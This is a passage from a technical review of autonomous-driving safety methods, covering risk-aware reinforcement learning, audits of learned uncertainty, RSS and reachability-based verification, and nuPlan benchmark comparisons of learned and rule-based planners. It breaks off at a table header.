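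### Ranking goals instead of adding them up

RUDC still adds safety, progress and smoothness into one reward, with −50 for a collision and +50 for arriving. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that a weighted sum lets a gain in progress or comfort make up for a loss of safety. They rank the objectives instead, with safety first, followed by risk (keeping clear of other vehicles), lane keeping, progress and comfort.

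One approach trains a network to learn a separate return distribution for each objective. The policy starts with safety and removes any action that is worse than another by more than a set tolerance. It treats the remaining actions as tied on safety and compares them on risk, then on each later objective in turn. The tolerance matters because the estimates are noisy. Without it, the car might stand still for a negligible gain in clearance.

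To compare two actions on one objective, Abouelazm and colleagues construct an ideal from the best value that any action has at each quantile, and measure how far each action falls short of it. No action exceeds the ideal at any quantile, so an action's average shortfall is the ideal's mean minus the action's own mean. In the junction example, "go" falls short by 5.125 and "wait" by 5.625, and the difference of 0.5 is the difference between their means. If all actions share the same normalisation within an objective, as the description suggests, the method compares averages, although it is presented as a way to use the whole distribution. The method's caution then comes from the ranking and the separate reward for clearance, with no extra weight on bad tails.

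The policy was tested in the CARLA driving simulator at three junctions not used in training. The table gives collision rates, as percentages of attempts, at three traffic densities.

| Policy | Half traffic | Three-quarters | Full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, no ranking | 24.8 | 47.2 | 53.8 |
| Ranked, CVaR comparison, loose tolerance | 44.8 | 69.2 | 73.8 |
| Ranked, shortfall comparison, loose tolerance | 21.7 | 40.3 | 51.2 |
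| Ranked, shortfall comparison, tight tolerance | 17.5 | 31.4 | 35.3 |
| Same, but ranked only after training | 13.6 | 27.7 | 33.5 |

Ranking improved the results, but comparing actions by CVaR made them much worse, which Abouelazm and colleagues attribute to noise and to the information that CVaR discards. They choose the fourth policy as their best because it generally completed the route most often, with a success rate of 63.7% in full traffic against 43.4% for the weighted sum. However, the last policy had fewer collisions at every density, which is a drawback for a method that puts safety first. The difference in collision rates is about 2 to 4 percentage points, with standard deviations across runs of 2 to 5 points.

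### Learning which places are more dangerous

An end-to-end network can also learn about danger without estimating a return. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, train a network called DRiF to map the risk around the car. They argue that the true risk at a point on the road, unlike its distance, cannot be measured, so the network should learn only which of two points is more dangerous.

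For each training frame, they sample 300 points on the road and use hand-written rules to compare pairs of them. A point where the car and another vehicle would be at the same moment ranks highest. Next comes a point where their paths cross at different times, and then a point that another vehicle will merely occupy. For a pair in which point i is riskier than point j, the training loss is

max(0, m − (rᵢ − rⱼ))

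where rᵢ and rⱼ are the predicted risks and m is a margin. With a margin of 1, predictions of 2.0 and 1.5 give a loss of 0.5, and the loss disappears once the gap reaches 1.

In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in CARLA, Tian and colleagues report consistent improvements in driving score, success rate and collision measures. The method has clear limits as evidence of safety. Adding 100 to every value on the map leaves the loss unchanged, so the map can rank places within a scene but cannot indicate whether the whole scene is dangerous. People wrote the rules and thresholds that produce the rankings. The map also does not constrain the planner, which benefits indirectly because the risk map and the planned path come from the same internal features.

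### Setting the level of caution at run time

Two further methods let an operator change how cautious a policy is without retraining it. Neither study tested its method on cars.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, tested policies in simulation on a boat in vortices and an indoor drone. They show that a fixed CVaR level can perform badly. On the hardest boat course, an implicit quantile network reached its goal in 73.3% of attempts when it used the average outcome, but in 17.3% when it used the worst 25% of outcomes. Most of the failures were collisions or departures from the course.

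Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to CVaR ignoring three-quarters of the distribution. Another likely reason is that they had trained this network to choose actions by their average return. Its quantiles therefore describe what happens if the boat takes one action and then maximises the average return, whereas the boat using CVaR does so at every step.

Their alternative trains the network with many different weightings of the quantiles. At run time, it scores each action by its worst average over all weightings close to uniform. The worst-case weighting of each return z is proportional to exp(−λz), where λ is now a positive number chosen separately for each action. Lower returns therefore get exponentially more weight, as in entropic risk. On the hardest boat course, the success rate was 86.7%, compared with 82.7% for the same network using the plain average. On the drone course,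 the rates were 84.3% and 84.0%.

The setting that worked best was only slightly risk-averse. For small departures from uniform weights, the score is roughly the average minus √(2ρ) standard deviations, where ρ is the size of the permitted departure. Zhang and colleagues chose a ρ of 0.005 for the boat, which subtracts a tenth of a standard deviation. This would still make the car wait in the junction example, because the returns for "go" are so spread out.

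The second method uses a diffusion model, which generates a plan by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. *RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) adds a distributional critic that steers each step towards plans with a better CVaR. On a simulated running robot, computing CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes gave a mean return of 408 across all runs and 305 across the worst tenth. Computing it over the worst 20% gave 452 and 271, so the 5% setting lowered the overall average but improved the worst runs. In a task where a four-legged robot had to avoid a hazardous area, the robot spent 269 time steps there with RS-Diffuser, compared with 292 with the best previous method and about 1,900 with a diffusion method that had no risk objective.

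Gong trains the critic on the returns that actually followed each recorded plan, without bootstrapping. This may matter more than the diffusion model, because bootstrapping is a leading suspected cause of the failures that provide the strongest evidence against learned risk estimates.

### Can the learned tail be trusted?

That evidence comes from Prasad (2026). *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* compares learned return distributions with actual returns. Prasad trained 33 agents with three common distributional methods on three simplified Atari-style games, then looked for states where the learned distributions implied a risk trade-off between the two best actions, meaning that neither was better at every quantile. In the junction example, the critic implies such a trade-off because "go" is worse at the lowest quantile and better at the other seven.

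A game can restart from a saved state, so Prasad could play each action out 2,000 times and measure the true distribution of returns. In the 2% of states with the largest implied trade-offs, the measurements refuted 40% to 95% of those trade-offs, depending on the method and the game. When he randomly shuffled one method's largest trade-offs among the states, the refutation rate was 81%, compared with 79% for the real ones, so the critics were no better than chance at locating risk. In some Breakout states, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 continuations gave the same return, but the network still produced two wide, crossing distributions.

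Prasad tested whether the audit could detect real risk by building a corridor in which the agent repeatedly chose between a safe reward and a coin-flip gamble of known size. The audit confirmed 97% of the trade-offs there, and the learned sizes had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones.

Acting on the bad estimates had mixed effects. At the flagged states in Breakout, choosing by the learned CVaR picked the truly safer action 81% of the time, compared with 44% for choosing by the average. In Seaquest, choosing by CVaR picked the safer action only 34% of the time, compared with 63% for the average, so the risk-averse choice was usually the more dangerous one. Prasad found nothing in the network's output that an operator could use to tell which situation applied.

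He also tried three repairs. Training the agent to maximise CVaR did not help. An ensemble of five reduced the false trade-offs in two games but left the estimates almost uncorrelated with the truth. Recalibration, which adjusts the estimates to match measured outcomes, worked in the corridor, but in the games it passed the audit only by shrinking the implied trade-offs until none of the real ones remained.

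A predictor can be well calibrated and still be useless for deciding which van to pull out in front of. If one van driver in twenty accelerates when a car signals, a predictor that gives every driver a 5% chance of accelerating is perfectly calibrated on average, but it doesn't distinguish the drivers who will accelerate from those who won't.

RUDC relies on CVaR training and an ensemble, two of the repairs that failed. Its critics may still be accurate. The games contained few real trade-offs of the size that the networks implied, but a busy junction has many, and in the corridor the critics learned real trade-offs well. Li and colleagues report a close fit for the network that corrects their barrier function, but they report no comparable check of the critics' tails, which their simulator would make possible.

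The corridor is also much easier than driving because both outcomes of a coin flip appear often in the data, while a crash may hardly ever appear. RUDC's memory holds 100,000 steps, or 2.8 hours of driving. If a crossing takes ten seconds, that is 1,000 crossings, so a crash with a probability of one in a thousand would appear once on average, and not at all 37% of the time. If the memory contained no crash, all five critics would rate the manoeuvre as safe. Choosing the action with the best estimated tail makes this worse, because it favours actions whose dangers the critics have underestimated.

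An audit of a driving critic would face the same shortage. Measuring a crash probability of one in a thousand to within about 10% would take around 100,000 simulated attempts per action in each situation. Each copy of a saved state also needs fresh random numbers. Prasad's first audit did not provide them, so every continuation was identical and all of the risk appeared to be false.

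## What can rules prove about a driving policy?

Engineers can prove that a car following a given rule will not cause certain kinds of collision, provided that the car's perception is correct and other road users stay within stated limits. The proof needs no crash data, whose scarcity makes learned risk estimates hard to trust. It also doesn't depend on how the policy chooses its manoeuvres, so engineers can use the rule to constrain a learned policy. However, each of the proof's assumptions needs its own evidence.

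### A following distance with a proof

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), by researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas for five common-sense rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

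The first rule requires a safe following distance. To derive it, suppose that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The following car needs a response time ρ before it brakes, and in the worst case it accelerates during that time. It then brakes at no less than a guaranteed minimum. The two cars avoid a collision if the gap at the start is at least the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's:

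d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the follower's speed, u is the leader's speed, a is the follower's maximum acceleration during the response time, b is its minimum braking, and B is the leader's maximum braking. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

Suppose one car follows another, both at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The follower has a response time of 0.5 s, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The leader brakes at 8 m/s² or less. In the worst case, the follower covers 15.4 m during the response time, reaches 31.5 m/s and needs another 124.0 m to stop, for a total of 139.4 m. The leader stops in 56.3 m, so the gap must be about 83 m. The two-second rule would give 60 m.

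The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| As above | 83 m |
| Lead car can brake at 9 m/s² | 89 m |
| Lead car can stop instantly | 139 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 111 m |
| Own braking of only 3 m/s² | 125 m |
| Own braking of at least 6 m/s² | 42 m |

If the lead car brakes at 9 m/s² and the follower has left only 83 m, the guarantee no longer holds. In the worst case, the follower hits the stopped car at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h, though a follower that brakes at 5 m/s² would still stop in time. The follower's own braking matters even more. A wet road that cuts it from 4 to 3 m/s² adds 41 m to the distance the follower needs.

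Besides a safe distance, the following car needs a rule for what to do when the gap becomes too short. Under RSS, it may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. If it is standing still, it must not set off while the gap is unsafe. The proof is by induction, starting from a safe situation. When the gap first becomes unsafe, it has only just fallen to the minimum, which by the formula leaves enough room to stop. The car therefore either regains a safe gap or stops without a collision, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe.

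RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close in both directions, and the required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. For example, a car that drifts towards its neighbour must stop drifting, while a car that closes in from behind must brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that cars on a multi-lane road would never collide if they all followed these rules.

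Proofs can contain mistakes too. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) gives a corrected derivation, published after an engineer at a parts supplier found a small error in the original. The formula can also give too short a distance when the conditions of its proof don't hold. The proof assumes that the leader can brake harder than the follower's guaranteed minimum. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, but the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the leader at no more than 4 m/s², the formula gives a distance of zero. The follower actually needs about 2.4 m, because it closes in before its stronger brakes take effect.

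Machine-checked proofs reduce this kind of risk. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to show that the lengthwise part of RSS prevents collisions, and extends the proof to Python code that runs in simulation. The full set of rules is harder to formalise. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the original RSS paper gives equations of motion but no logical formulation of the rules, so nobody can derive what they jointly imply.

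### Checking every legal move

RSS has a formula for each kind of encounter. Set-based verification instead computes everywhere each road user could legally be in the next few seconds, and lets the car carry out only motions that avoid all of those places. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tested this method on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University. Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) then developed it into a safety layer that works with any planner.

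In Pek, Koschi and Althoff's *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, the layer first predicts the positions each road user could reach, starting from a range of measured positions and speeds to allow for sensor error. The prediction limits acceleration and excludes reversing, accelerating beyond a set speed, and moving into a lane for oncoming traffic.

Even with these limits, the predicted regions grow quickly. If a car at 20 m/s can brake or accelerate at 8 m/s², it could be anywhere along an 8 m stretch of road after one second and a 32 m stretch after two. If a checker predicted ten seconds ahead, these regions would block the whole road and it would reject nearly every plan.

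The layer therefore verifies only the beginning of a plan and attaches a fail-safe trajectory as an escape route. A car pulling out to pass a lorry, for example, may have an eight-second plan based on what the van behind will probably do. The layer looks for the last moment in that plan at which the car could still escape, whatever legal move the van makes. It then computes a fail-safe trajectory from that moment, perhaps back into the lane behind the lorry. This trajectory has to end in a state in which the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still where stopping is allowed.

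The car can execute the plan only if both parts pass the check. In the next cycle, the layer tries to verify a new plan with a new escape. If the new pair fails the check, the car continues with the old verified plan and its escape. This gives another proof by induction that a car starting from a standstill always has a verified way to reach a safe state.

In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff let the car escape by either stopping or swerving. With the limits they used in road tests, a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 50 km/h has to start braking about 28 m away, but can wait until about 17 m to swerve into a free lane. These distances are calculated from their formulas, with braking of 4 m/s², sideways acceleration of 8 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 s. When the car can swerve, the layer can therefore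 leave the planner in control for longer.

### How the checks performed

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series. In one, they gave the car a planner that picked random speeds and weaved from side to side without reacting to obstacles. The car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy vehicle before the safety layer took over and stopped it just in front. In another, a simulated car cut in about 45 m ahead and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, the BMW swerved round a foam pedestrian whose movements the team simulated. Each safety check took 13 to 26 milliseconds in these three scenarios.

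The car stayed safe in all 127 experiments. This is good evidence that a real vehicle can follow the escape trajectories and that the software runs fast enough. It is weaker evidence about ordinary traffic, because the team staged the dangers and often supplied the other vehicle's movements directly to the car's computer.

In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested the layer on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that did not account for other traffic. According to TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020), the layer looks three to six seconds ahead, and Althoff concluded from the simulations that it did not reduce driving performance.

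A separate study by Pek and Althoff shows in more detail how often the layer would interfere. They recorded four drives by a human driver on a 17 km route near Munich and later checked the driver's inputs as if a planner had produced them. On the drive with the most interventions, the layer rejected 101 of 6,157 inputs, or 1.64%.

The published percentages imply that 47 of the rejections were justified and 54 were not. Of the justified ones, 26 came from the driver following too closely, 18 from high uncertainty about the surroundings, and 3 from a pedestrian suddenly entering the road. Of the unjustified ones, 33 occurred because the prediction did not include right-of-way rules, and 14 because the optimisation software failed. The other 7 came from a car that turned into a parking area outside the map, after which the layer assumed the car could drive anywhere.

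Most of these causes look fixable. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. But the layer never controlled the car in this study, so the recordings can't show how drivers behind it would have reacted to unexpected braking.

### What the proofs leave out

RSS and set-based verification both address whether a car makes safe driving decisions when its hardware and software work correctly, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call nominal safety. Functional safety, which concerns faults in the hardware and software, needs separate evidence.

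The proofs also don't rule out every collision, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop another driver from hitting it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident, and Pek, Manzinger and colleagues use the term "legal safety" for a similar aim. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* claims that applying RSS to any driving policy guarantees this. That claim is too strong unless it assumes that the car perceives the situation correctly.

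Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the sensors' field of view. Their method allows for errors in a pedestrian's measured position, but not for a pedestrian the sensors miss. The feasibility check in Mazouchi and colleagues' planner has the same weakness.

Other people's illegal behaviour is a second gap. If someone breaks a rule, the Munich layer stops assuming they will obey it and predicts a wider range of movements. This is sensible, but it happens after the violation, when the car may be relying on an escape manoeuvre that the layer verified under the old assumption.

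The numerical limits matter as much as the traffic rules. In their road tests, Pek and Althoff assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s and accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s². A child who runs into the road at 3 m/s breaks both limits. Pek and Althoff also assumed that other vehicles accelerate at no more than 5 m/s², whereas Pek, Koschi and Althoff had used 8 m/s². If two cars are travelling at 50 km/h and the follower has the same limits as in the swerving example, the follower needs a gap of about 9 m when the lead car brakes at 5 m/s², and about 16 m when it brakes at 8 m/s². A proof based on the lower figure therefore doesn't cover an ordinary emergency stop on a dry road.

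Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other road users follow common-sense rules, which they may not do. The criticism is fair, but their own guarantee also depends on how others behave. The main advantage of their guarantee is that its assumptions are explicit, so an authority can inspect them and ask for data on how often drivers violate them.

Rules can also conflict. RSS avoids many conflicts by considering one other vehicle at a time. Each vehicle sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this could fail if a car also had to speed up when someone approached quickly from behind, because it might have to brake for the car in front at the same time. Merging roads can also create conflicts, because keeping straight relative to one road can mean drifting sideways relative to another.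 RSS handles this with separate definitions for roads that meet.

Traffic law adds more conflicts. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* says that if an object suddenly appears in the car's path, the car should veer into the next lane if this won't cause another crash, even though doing so breaks rules about lane lines. A checker that treats every traffic rule as absolute would block the swerve, so its designers have to rank the rules, and the proof depends on that ranking.

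Finally, safety rules don't ensure that a car is useful, since a parked car satisfies most of them. If RSS assumed that the lead car could stop instantly, its guarantee would be much harder to break, but the required 139 m gap would make normal motorway traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these limits because the limits determine what every driver may assume about the others. Regulators would have to leave some rare events outside the proof, and they can't decide how many by mathematics alone.

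### Three ways to put rules around a learned policy

Action masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Suppose a learned policy assigns an expected cost of 6 to pulling out, 10 to staying behind the lorry, and 12 to braking. If the checker finds that the van could legally reach the gap, it removes pulling out, and the policy chooses the better of the two remaining actions, which is staying behind the lorry.

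*SanDRA* (2025) applies a closely related method to a large language model. The model ranks driving actions, and the checker works down the list until it can verify one as safe. The checker tests for collisions against every legal movement of the vehicle ahead, but in the car-following example it tests the safe-distance rule only against that vehicle's most likely movement. The guarantee against collisions is therefore stronger than the guarantee of keeping a safe distance.

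Masking can remove every action, so the car still needs a verified fallback, which *SanDRA* computes in parallel. A policy trained without the mask may also work poorly with it. For example, it might keep closing in on the lorry to pull out, then have to brake each time the checker blocks the manoeuvre. Training with the mask avoids this, but the policy may then learn to rely on the checker, which would make any gap in the checker's rules more dangerous.

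The second method, used by the Munich layer, keeps the policy's proposal if it passes the check and otherwise switches to a verified fallback. The guarantee holds in full for a learned policy because the proof doesn't depend on how the policy produced its plan. RUDC's barrier-function filter is a variation that changes the proposed action as little as possible, but its learned adjustments invalidate the original proof.

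Pek, Koschi and Althoff store the last verified escape in separate memory, so the car can still carry it out if the main computer fails. They argue that only the safety layer would need certification, and that developers could update the planner freely. The argument goes too far, because the layer needs a list of surrounding objects, and the perception system that supplies the list needs evidence too. An end-to-end network may not produce such a list, in which case the car needs a second perception system for the safety layer.

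*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires each driving behaviour, such as following a lane or changing lanes, to supply both a planned trajectory and a fail-safe one. A verifier checks that the car can physically follow the planned trajectory, that this trajectory obeys traffic rules, and that the fail-safe trajectory avoids a collision even if other road users behave as badly as the model allows. If any check fails, the system tries fallback layers.

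The third method is arbitration, in which two or more planners propose trajectories and a separate component selects one. Usually one planner is learned and the other is classical, with hand-written rules. Arbitration preserves a guarantee only if the selecting component verifies the trajectory it chooses and always has at least one verified option. Selecting a trajectory by score alone doesn't provide a proof.

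*DriveVer* (2026) describes a learned evaluator that checks and refines the trajectories of end-to-end planners while they drive. It raised the DiffusionDrive planner's score on a benchmark by 0.9 points and helped a stronger planner slightly. In one example, it corrected a path that would have hit a bus. These improvements are useful, but a higher average score doesn't establish that the evaluator will catch the next dangerous path.

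Learned components can also be part of the proof itself. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) uses a neural network to make set-based checks more efficient. A network that approximates where a vehicle could go preserves the guarantee only if someone has proved a limit on its error, because it could otherwise leave out a reachable position where the vehicle would collide.

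### What NVIDIA and Waymo have published

NVIDIA described an arbitration design at an industry event in Japan on 29 September 2026. As reported in 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026), a classical stack and a reasoning stack, each a complete set of driving software, generate one trajectory each, and an arbitration layer evaluates them and selects one in real time. The reasoning stack uses NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which can generate verbal explanations of their decisions. The largest, announced in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters, and NVIDIA compresses it to about 2 billion for use in a car.

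The design fits NVIDIA's earlier safety report, which recommends adding guardrails and good estimates of uncertainty to generative AI in cars. At the same event, a PwC consultant described such hybrids of rule-based safety constraints and end-to-end AI as the mainstream approach.

Waymo's onboard layer for checking proposed trajectories is closer to fallback switching. It combines fixed limits with reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, although Waymo calls it a "hard backstop".

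It is unclear how much of a formal guarantee either design keeps. The description of NVIDIA's arbitration layer leaves out how the layer compares the two trajectories and what happens if both are unsafe. Waymo's description doesn't distinguish checks that follow fixed formulas from those that depend on learned judgement. The distinction matters because a fixed formula could support a proof like the one for RSS, whereas a learned judgement needs test results, including how often it misses a dangerous path.

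The claim that two stacks fail independently also needs evidence. If each proposed a dangerous path in one situation in a thousand, and their errors were unrelated, both would do so in only one situation in a million. But stacks that share cameras can fail together in fog, and stacks whose developers used the same recordings can make the same mistakes. The one-in-a-million figure would then be far too low.

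### When the checker intervenes too often

If a driving policy is already good, most overrides can be unnecessary even with a nearly perfect checker. Suppose one in 10,000 of the policy's proposals is dangerous, and the checker catches 99% of the dangerous ones but wrongly rejects one in 1,000 of the safe ones. In a million proposals, it stops 99 dangerous ones and about 1,000 safe ones, so roughly ten in eleven overrides are unnecessary. Improving the policy increases that share, because there are fewer dangerous proposals to catch while the number of false alarms hardly changes.

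An unnecessary override can make a car brake for no visible reason and surprise the driver behind. Under the Munich proof, a resulting rear-end crash is the other driver's fault, because that driver had to keep a safe distance, but the passengers may still be hurt. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024) also warn that frequent replanning can make a car's behaviour inconsistent and confuse other road users.

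Strict following distances can trigger repeated braking in dense traffic. Drivers on a busy motorway tend to move into an 83 m gap. Suppose one moves in 40 m ahead of the automated car and holds a steady 30 m/s (108 km/h). If the automated car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs about 1.3 seconds to restore a safe distance under the RSS formula, and its speed drops from 108 to 89 km/h. The gap is then about 43 m and keeps growing while the automated car is slower than the car ahead, and another driver can move in.

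Overrides also weaken the test evidence for the learned policy. After the checker brakes or swerves, the policy regains control at a speed and position that it might never have reached on its own, and perhaps never encountered in training. Tests of the policy alone therefore no longer show how the car will drive. Developers have to test the policy and checker together, and count overrides as well as collisions, because a filter can reduce violations and still leave the car stuck at a junction, as RUDC's standard filter did.

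A checker can reduce the disruption by repairing a plan instead of discarding it. Lin and colleagues' method changes planned trajectories that break traffic rules. It works while the car is moving and has been tried in real-world driving. In one example, the repaired plan makes the car halt before the stop line for the required time. Better predictions also help. Adding right-of-way rules to the Munich layer could have prevented up to 33 of its 54 unjustified rejections, but the proof would then also depend on other drivers giving way when they should.

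## How do learned and rule-based planners compare in the same tests?

The best learned planners now beat the best-known rule-based planner on nuPlan, a benchmark that recreates recorded city traffic. In 2023 the rule-based planner was ahead. Planners that combine learning and rules do about as well as the best learned planners. Some textbook methods still beat a learned planner when both rely on imperfect camera perception. These scores are better evidence about ordinary driving than about serious crashes.

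### How a closed-loop score works

In a nuPlan test, the planner drives a simulated car for 15 seconds in a scene from a real recording. The usual test set, Val14, has 1,118 scenes of 14 types, such as starting a left turn or waiting for a pedestrian. In non-reactive mode, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does. In reactive mode, a car-following formula controls most of them, so they can brake for the planner's car.

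*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes how nuPlan scores each run from 0 to 100. A weighted average of progress, time to collision, comfort and obedience to the speed limit is multiplied by factors for at-fault collisions, leaving the road and driving against traffic. A violation of one of these last three can reduce the score for the whole scene to zero. The final score is the average over all scenes.

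If a planner scores 95 in every scene it completes safely and 0 in the one scene in a hundred where it crashes, it averages 94.05. The 1% crash rate lowers its average by only about one point, roughly as much as driving a little too slowly in every scene would.

### Why copying human drivers is a poor test

Guan and colleagues criticise the shortcut of comparing a planned path with a human driver's recorded one, which is called an open-loop test. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), from the driving research group KE:SAI, shows how badly such a test can mislead. In its example, the recorded driver is travelling at 100 km/h. A planner that stays in the lane but slows to 70 km/h has an average error of 18.75 m, about twenty times the 0.90 m error of a planner that keeps its speed but swerves 1.8 m off the road.

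Even a perfect copy of the human driver's path can do badly in closed loop. Le Large and colleagues report scores for replaying the recorded drive exactly, which has an open-loop error of zero. The replay scores 93.5 on Val14 when the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, but 80.3 when they react, because the replayed car does not respond to them. On interPlan, an extension of nuPlan with rare situations such as crashed cars in the road, the replay scores 14.8.

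Learned planners can also get a low error by simply continuing at the car's present speed, because in most recordings the speed changes little over the next second. A planner that does this brakes too late when the lorry ahead slows down. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) lists several published examples of such shortcuts. In one, a small network that uses the car's own motion has an average error of 0.35 m, compared with 0.65 m for the planner in UniAD, a well-known end-to-end model.

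Adding a collision check doesn't make the open-loop test reliable. *Look* compared UniAD's planner with a textbook planner on the same recordings. The textbook planner collided less often than UniAD's under a precise check of the car's outline (0.14% against 0.53%), but more often under a coarser check (0.75% against 0.28%). Most of the extra collisions came from two scenes in which the car was standing still and the coarse check put its outline in the wrong place.

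### The rule-based planner that won in 2023

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues published PDM-Closed in 2023, and it had the best closed-loop score on nuPlan at the time. It extends the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula that Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + v(v − u)/(2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, u the speed of the vehicle ahead and s the gap between them. The desired gap s* depends on a minimum gap s₀, a time headway T, and comfortable rates of acceleration a and braking b. On an empty road, the last term in the brackets disappears and the car accelerates until it reaches its target speed.

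The car in the earlier example is doing 100 km/h, 60 m behind a lorry doing 80 km/h. With a target speed of 100 km/h, s₀ at 1 m, T at 1.5 s, a at 1 m/s² and b at 2 m/s², the desired gap is 97 m and the car brakes at 2.6 m/s². It eventually settles about 45 m behind the lorry and stays there, because the formula has no term for changing lanes.

PDM-Closed first searches the map for a sequence of lanes to follow. It then uses the IDM to generate 15 proposals by combining five target speeds (from 20% to 100% of the speed limit) with three positions (the centre of the lane and 1 m to either side). For each proposal, it simulates how the car would move while all other road users keep their present velocity. It scores the results on rule compliance, progress and comfort, and picks the best. It also makes an emergency stop if the car is moving slowly and the simulation predicts an at-fault collision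 within two seconds.

On Val14 in non-reactive mode, PDM-Closed scores 92.8, the IDM alone scores 75.6, and UrbanDriver, an earlier learned planner, scores 68.6. PDM-Closed has two advantages that a car on the road would not have. It receives the exact positions of surrounding objects and a detailed map, and its scoring function closely resembles the benchmark's. But Look built a textbook planner with its own cost function that scores 90.0, which suggests that copying the benchmark's scoring isn't the main reason rule-based planners do well on this test.

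### Rare situations expose both kinds

PDM-Closed can move only 1 m from the centre of its lane, so it can't drive round a crashed car that blocks the lane. On interPlan its score falls to 41.2. When Le Large and colleagues ran it with a stricter emergency stop, it scored 0 in scenes with crashed cars, 9 when it had to overtake a parked vehicle and 18 at construction sites.

These failures support the usual complaint that nobody can write rules for every situation, but planners that learned from recorded human driving did worse overall. On interPlan, Diffusion Planner scored 24.7 and FlowDrive scored 37.0. A version of FlowDrive with added rules scored 44.1. It did better than PDM-Closed in scenes with jaywalking pedestrians, 78 to 54, but much worse in dense traffic, 39 to 62. Each scenario type has only ten scenes, so one failure can change its score by up to ten points.

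A low score for PDM-Closed on a test of hard scenes is weak evidence against rule-based planners in general, because some of the difficulty comes from how researchers choose the scenes. *RAD-LAD* (2026) argues that benchmarks of rare situations partly reflect the limits of PDM-Closed's design, and reports that a more flexible rule-based planner does significantly better. Test14-hard, another nuPlan test set, is a clear example because its creators built it from scenes where PDM-Closed does poorly. In reactive traffic on that set, PDM-Closed scores 75.2, Look's textbook planner 79.3 and Diffusion Planner 69.2.

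Le Large and colleagues combined PDM-Closed with the rule-assisted version of FlowDrive in a system called Mosaic. At each step, Mosaic rejects any proposed path that it predicts will lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds. It then picks the better of the remaining paths, or brakes hard if there are none. On interPlan, Mosaic scored 54.1, ten points more than the better of its two planners. In tests with crashed cars in the road, each planner scored 0 alone, but Mosaic scored 30 by switching between them.

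### Planners that learn by driving

Reinforcement learning changed the ranking on ordinary nuPlan scenes. A planner trained only to imitate recordings has few examples of how to recover from its mistakes, because human drivers seldom make the same ones. Reinforcement learning can train it to recover in simulation.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) introduced GIGAFLOW, a policy trained entirely by self-play, without human driving data. It outperformed the previous best planners on three benchmarks, even though each of those planners had been trained for one benchmark. On Val14 with reactive traffic, it scored 93.8 and PDM-Closed scored 92.1.

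CaRL, also from 2025, uses reinforcement learning to output driving controls directly instead of planning a path. Sources differ on whether it beat PDM-Closed. Look, citing the CaRL paper, gives its Val14 scores as 91.3 in non-reactive traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic, both below PDM-Closed's. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, gives 93.9 and 93.1, which puts CaRL ahead. CarPlanner, another 2025 planner, uses reinforcement learning to build a path step by step. It is harder to compare because it doesn't appear in the nuPlan tables of *DriveZero*, Mosaic or Look's study.

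DriveZero reports the strongest published result for a purely learned planner in those tables. Its policy, DriveRL, has only 5.7 million parameters and trained for about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors, which ran up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once. Like PDM-Closed, DriveRL receives exact object positions and a map. The table lists its scores with those of other planners.

| Planner | Method | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive | Test14-hard, reactive | interPlan, reactive |
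|---|---|---|---|---|---|
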